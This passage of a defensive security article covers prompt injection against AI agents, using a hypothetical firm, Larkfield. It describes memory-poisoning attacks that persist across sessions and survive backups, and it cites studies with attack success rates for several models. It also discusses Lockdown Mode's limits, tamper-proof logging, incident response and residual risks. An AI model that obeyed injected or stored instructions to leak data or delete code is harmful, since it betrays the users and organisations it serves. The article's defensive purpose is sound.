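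- Injections can still reach ChatGPT in stored web pages and uploaded files, and can make its answers wrong.
- Data may still get out through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques.
- The setting does not change ChatGPT's memory.
- It does not affect network access in Codex.

In company-managed accounts, Lockdown Mode does not turn off every connected app, so administrators have to choose which ones to allow. OpenAI advises them to consider who can see an action's result. An app that edits a document visible only to trusted colleagues is less useful to a thief than one that posts where outsiders can read it.

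In terms of the Rule of Two, Lockdown Mode removes much of ChatGPT's ability to communicate externally, partly by turning off its agent. That may suit a lawyer asking questions about confidential files, but Larkfield needs an agent that can act.

### Harmful instructions in memory

An injection that affects only one conversation ends with that conversation. But if the agent writes the attacker's instructions into a memory file, they return in later sessions. According to Anthropic, guidance files, shared folders and the saved state of scheduled agents can also carry the instructions into later sessions.

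HiddenLayer's demonstration against OpenClaw relied on this weakness. McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* that OpenClaw builds its standing instructions for each new session partly from files the agent can edit. They compare this with an established security rule that a program should not be able to change the code it is running. They propose a barrier the agent cannot bypass, with the user approving any change to its skills, tools or standing instructions.

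An attack can survive a server rebuild. Suppose Larkfield discovers an attack, wipes the machine, installs clean software, replaces every key, and then restores the agent's memory from the previous night's backup. If the backup contains the attacker's instructions, the new agent will load them as soon as it starts work.

*Zombie Agents* (2026) tested common ways of managing an agent's memory, such as cutting old text, summarising it and ranking entries by relevance. None reliably removed malicious instructions, and an agent carrying them could still appear useful on normal tasks.

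Warnings in the prompt are better at keeping malicious instructions out of an agent's memory than at stopping the agent from following them once they are stored. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested a safety reminder placed before and after the user's request. The reminder required the agent to get the user's confirmation before saving rules from outside sources and before disclosing information because of a stored rule. Fewer malicious instructions entered memory, especially from images and PDFs. But once the instructions were stored, attacks in later sessions succeeded nearly as often as without the reminder.

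How well prevention works depends on the model and the attack. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested prompts designed to make models refuse malicious memory entries. Almost no malicious entries got through with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, but a stronger version of the attack raised the share that got through from 6.2% to 64.6% with Kimi K2.6 and from 0.4% to 21.8% with DeepSeek v4. The paper recommends combining prevention with detection.

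The simplest protection is to give the agent no memory between tasks, though it may then have to work out the same problem repeatedly. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes this as a general tradeoff, because agents that readily save and retrieve memories do better on long jobs but are easier to poison.

Larkfield could compromise by letting the coding agent propose notes for staff to approve. The software would store approved notes outside the sandbox and record where each came from. If an email later turned out to be hostile, staff could then delete every note based on it. *Zombie Agents* also recommends recording origins, and checking any tool call that a memory has influenced. A monitor that uses data labels could do this checking.

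### Logs and recovery

Larkfield needs logs to find out what a misled agent did, and the agent must not be able to change them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person approves it. The proxy is a good place to record the agent's requests because it is outside the sandbox.

Anthropic points out that the log of a theft may show only authorised requests, so Larkfield should also record which emails, files and memories the agent had read. Staff can then trace an action back to its cause. McKerchar adds that monitoring software on the host may detect nothing wrong when an authorised agent deletes the wrong folder. Isolation can make monitoring harder. Anthropic's corporate customers found that their security software could not inspect activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets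 administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

The logs may also contain the attacker's text. After the February exercise, Anthropic's staff discussed the malicious prompt in an internal chat, then realised that some of the company's agents read that chat. They added a marker so they would notice if an agent picked it up. Larkfield's agents should not be able to read its incident notes.

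If Larkfield suspects that an attack has succeeded, it could respond in this order:

1. Stop the agents and close their network connections, but keep the logs and memory files as evidence.
2. Revoke every credential the agents or the proxy could use, and test that the old ones no longer work, since one of Cline's still did.
3. Trace the suspicious action back to an email, package or skill, and find out what else that source affected.
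4. Rebuild the sandboxes from an image and packages that staff have checked.
5. Review the memory, guidance files and skills, and restore only the entries whose source staff trust.
6. Undo harmful changes and tell any customers whose data the agent exposed.

Narrow tokens make the second step easier. Claude Cowork's sandbox receives a separate token for each session, and Anthropic can revoke it without revoking the user's own token. At Larkfield, staff could cut off one task without shutting down the whole support desk. Revoking a token prevents further use but does not recover data the attacker has already copied.

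### Larkfield before and after the redesign

The table assumes that Larkfield adopts all these measures and that they work as intended.

| Attack | Worst case before | Worst case after | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft through a hostile email | The attacker receives the customer list and other customers' correspondence | The attacker receives only their own correspondence and a fixed result from the coding agent | The agent cannot use one customer's case to help another |
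| Deletion of code | The agent deletes everything its token allows | The agent ruins a temporary copy, which staff discard | Staff have to apply every fix |
| Malicious package | It steals the tokens, the code and the customer list | It reads the code in one sandbox and may get it out through an approved destination | No unapproved packages and no open web access |
| False information | The agent misleads any customer or member of staff | The agent sends a false reply to the attacker, or staff accept a fix with a hidden flaw | Replies contain less technical detail |
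| Planted instructions | They affect every later job | They disappear with the sandbox, unless staff approve them as a note | The agent remembers only approved notes |

The most serious remaining danger is a harmful change to Larkfield's own product. A malicious package could alter a fix while the coding agent was preparing it, and staff might approve the fix without noticing. Containment would protect the existing code, but the altered fix would reach customers in the next release.

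Sources disagree about how much usefulness to give up. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks without sensitive data, which would probably rule out Larkfield's support mailbox. McKerchar has seen trials fail because restrictions left the agent unable to do anything valuable. Larkfield's redesigned agents could still handle routine faults, but would help least with unusual ones, where the customer's own description matters most.
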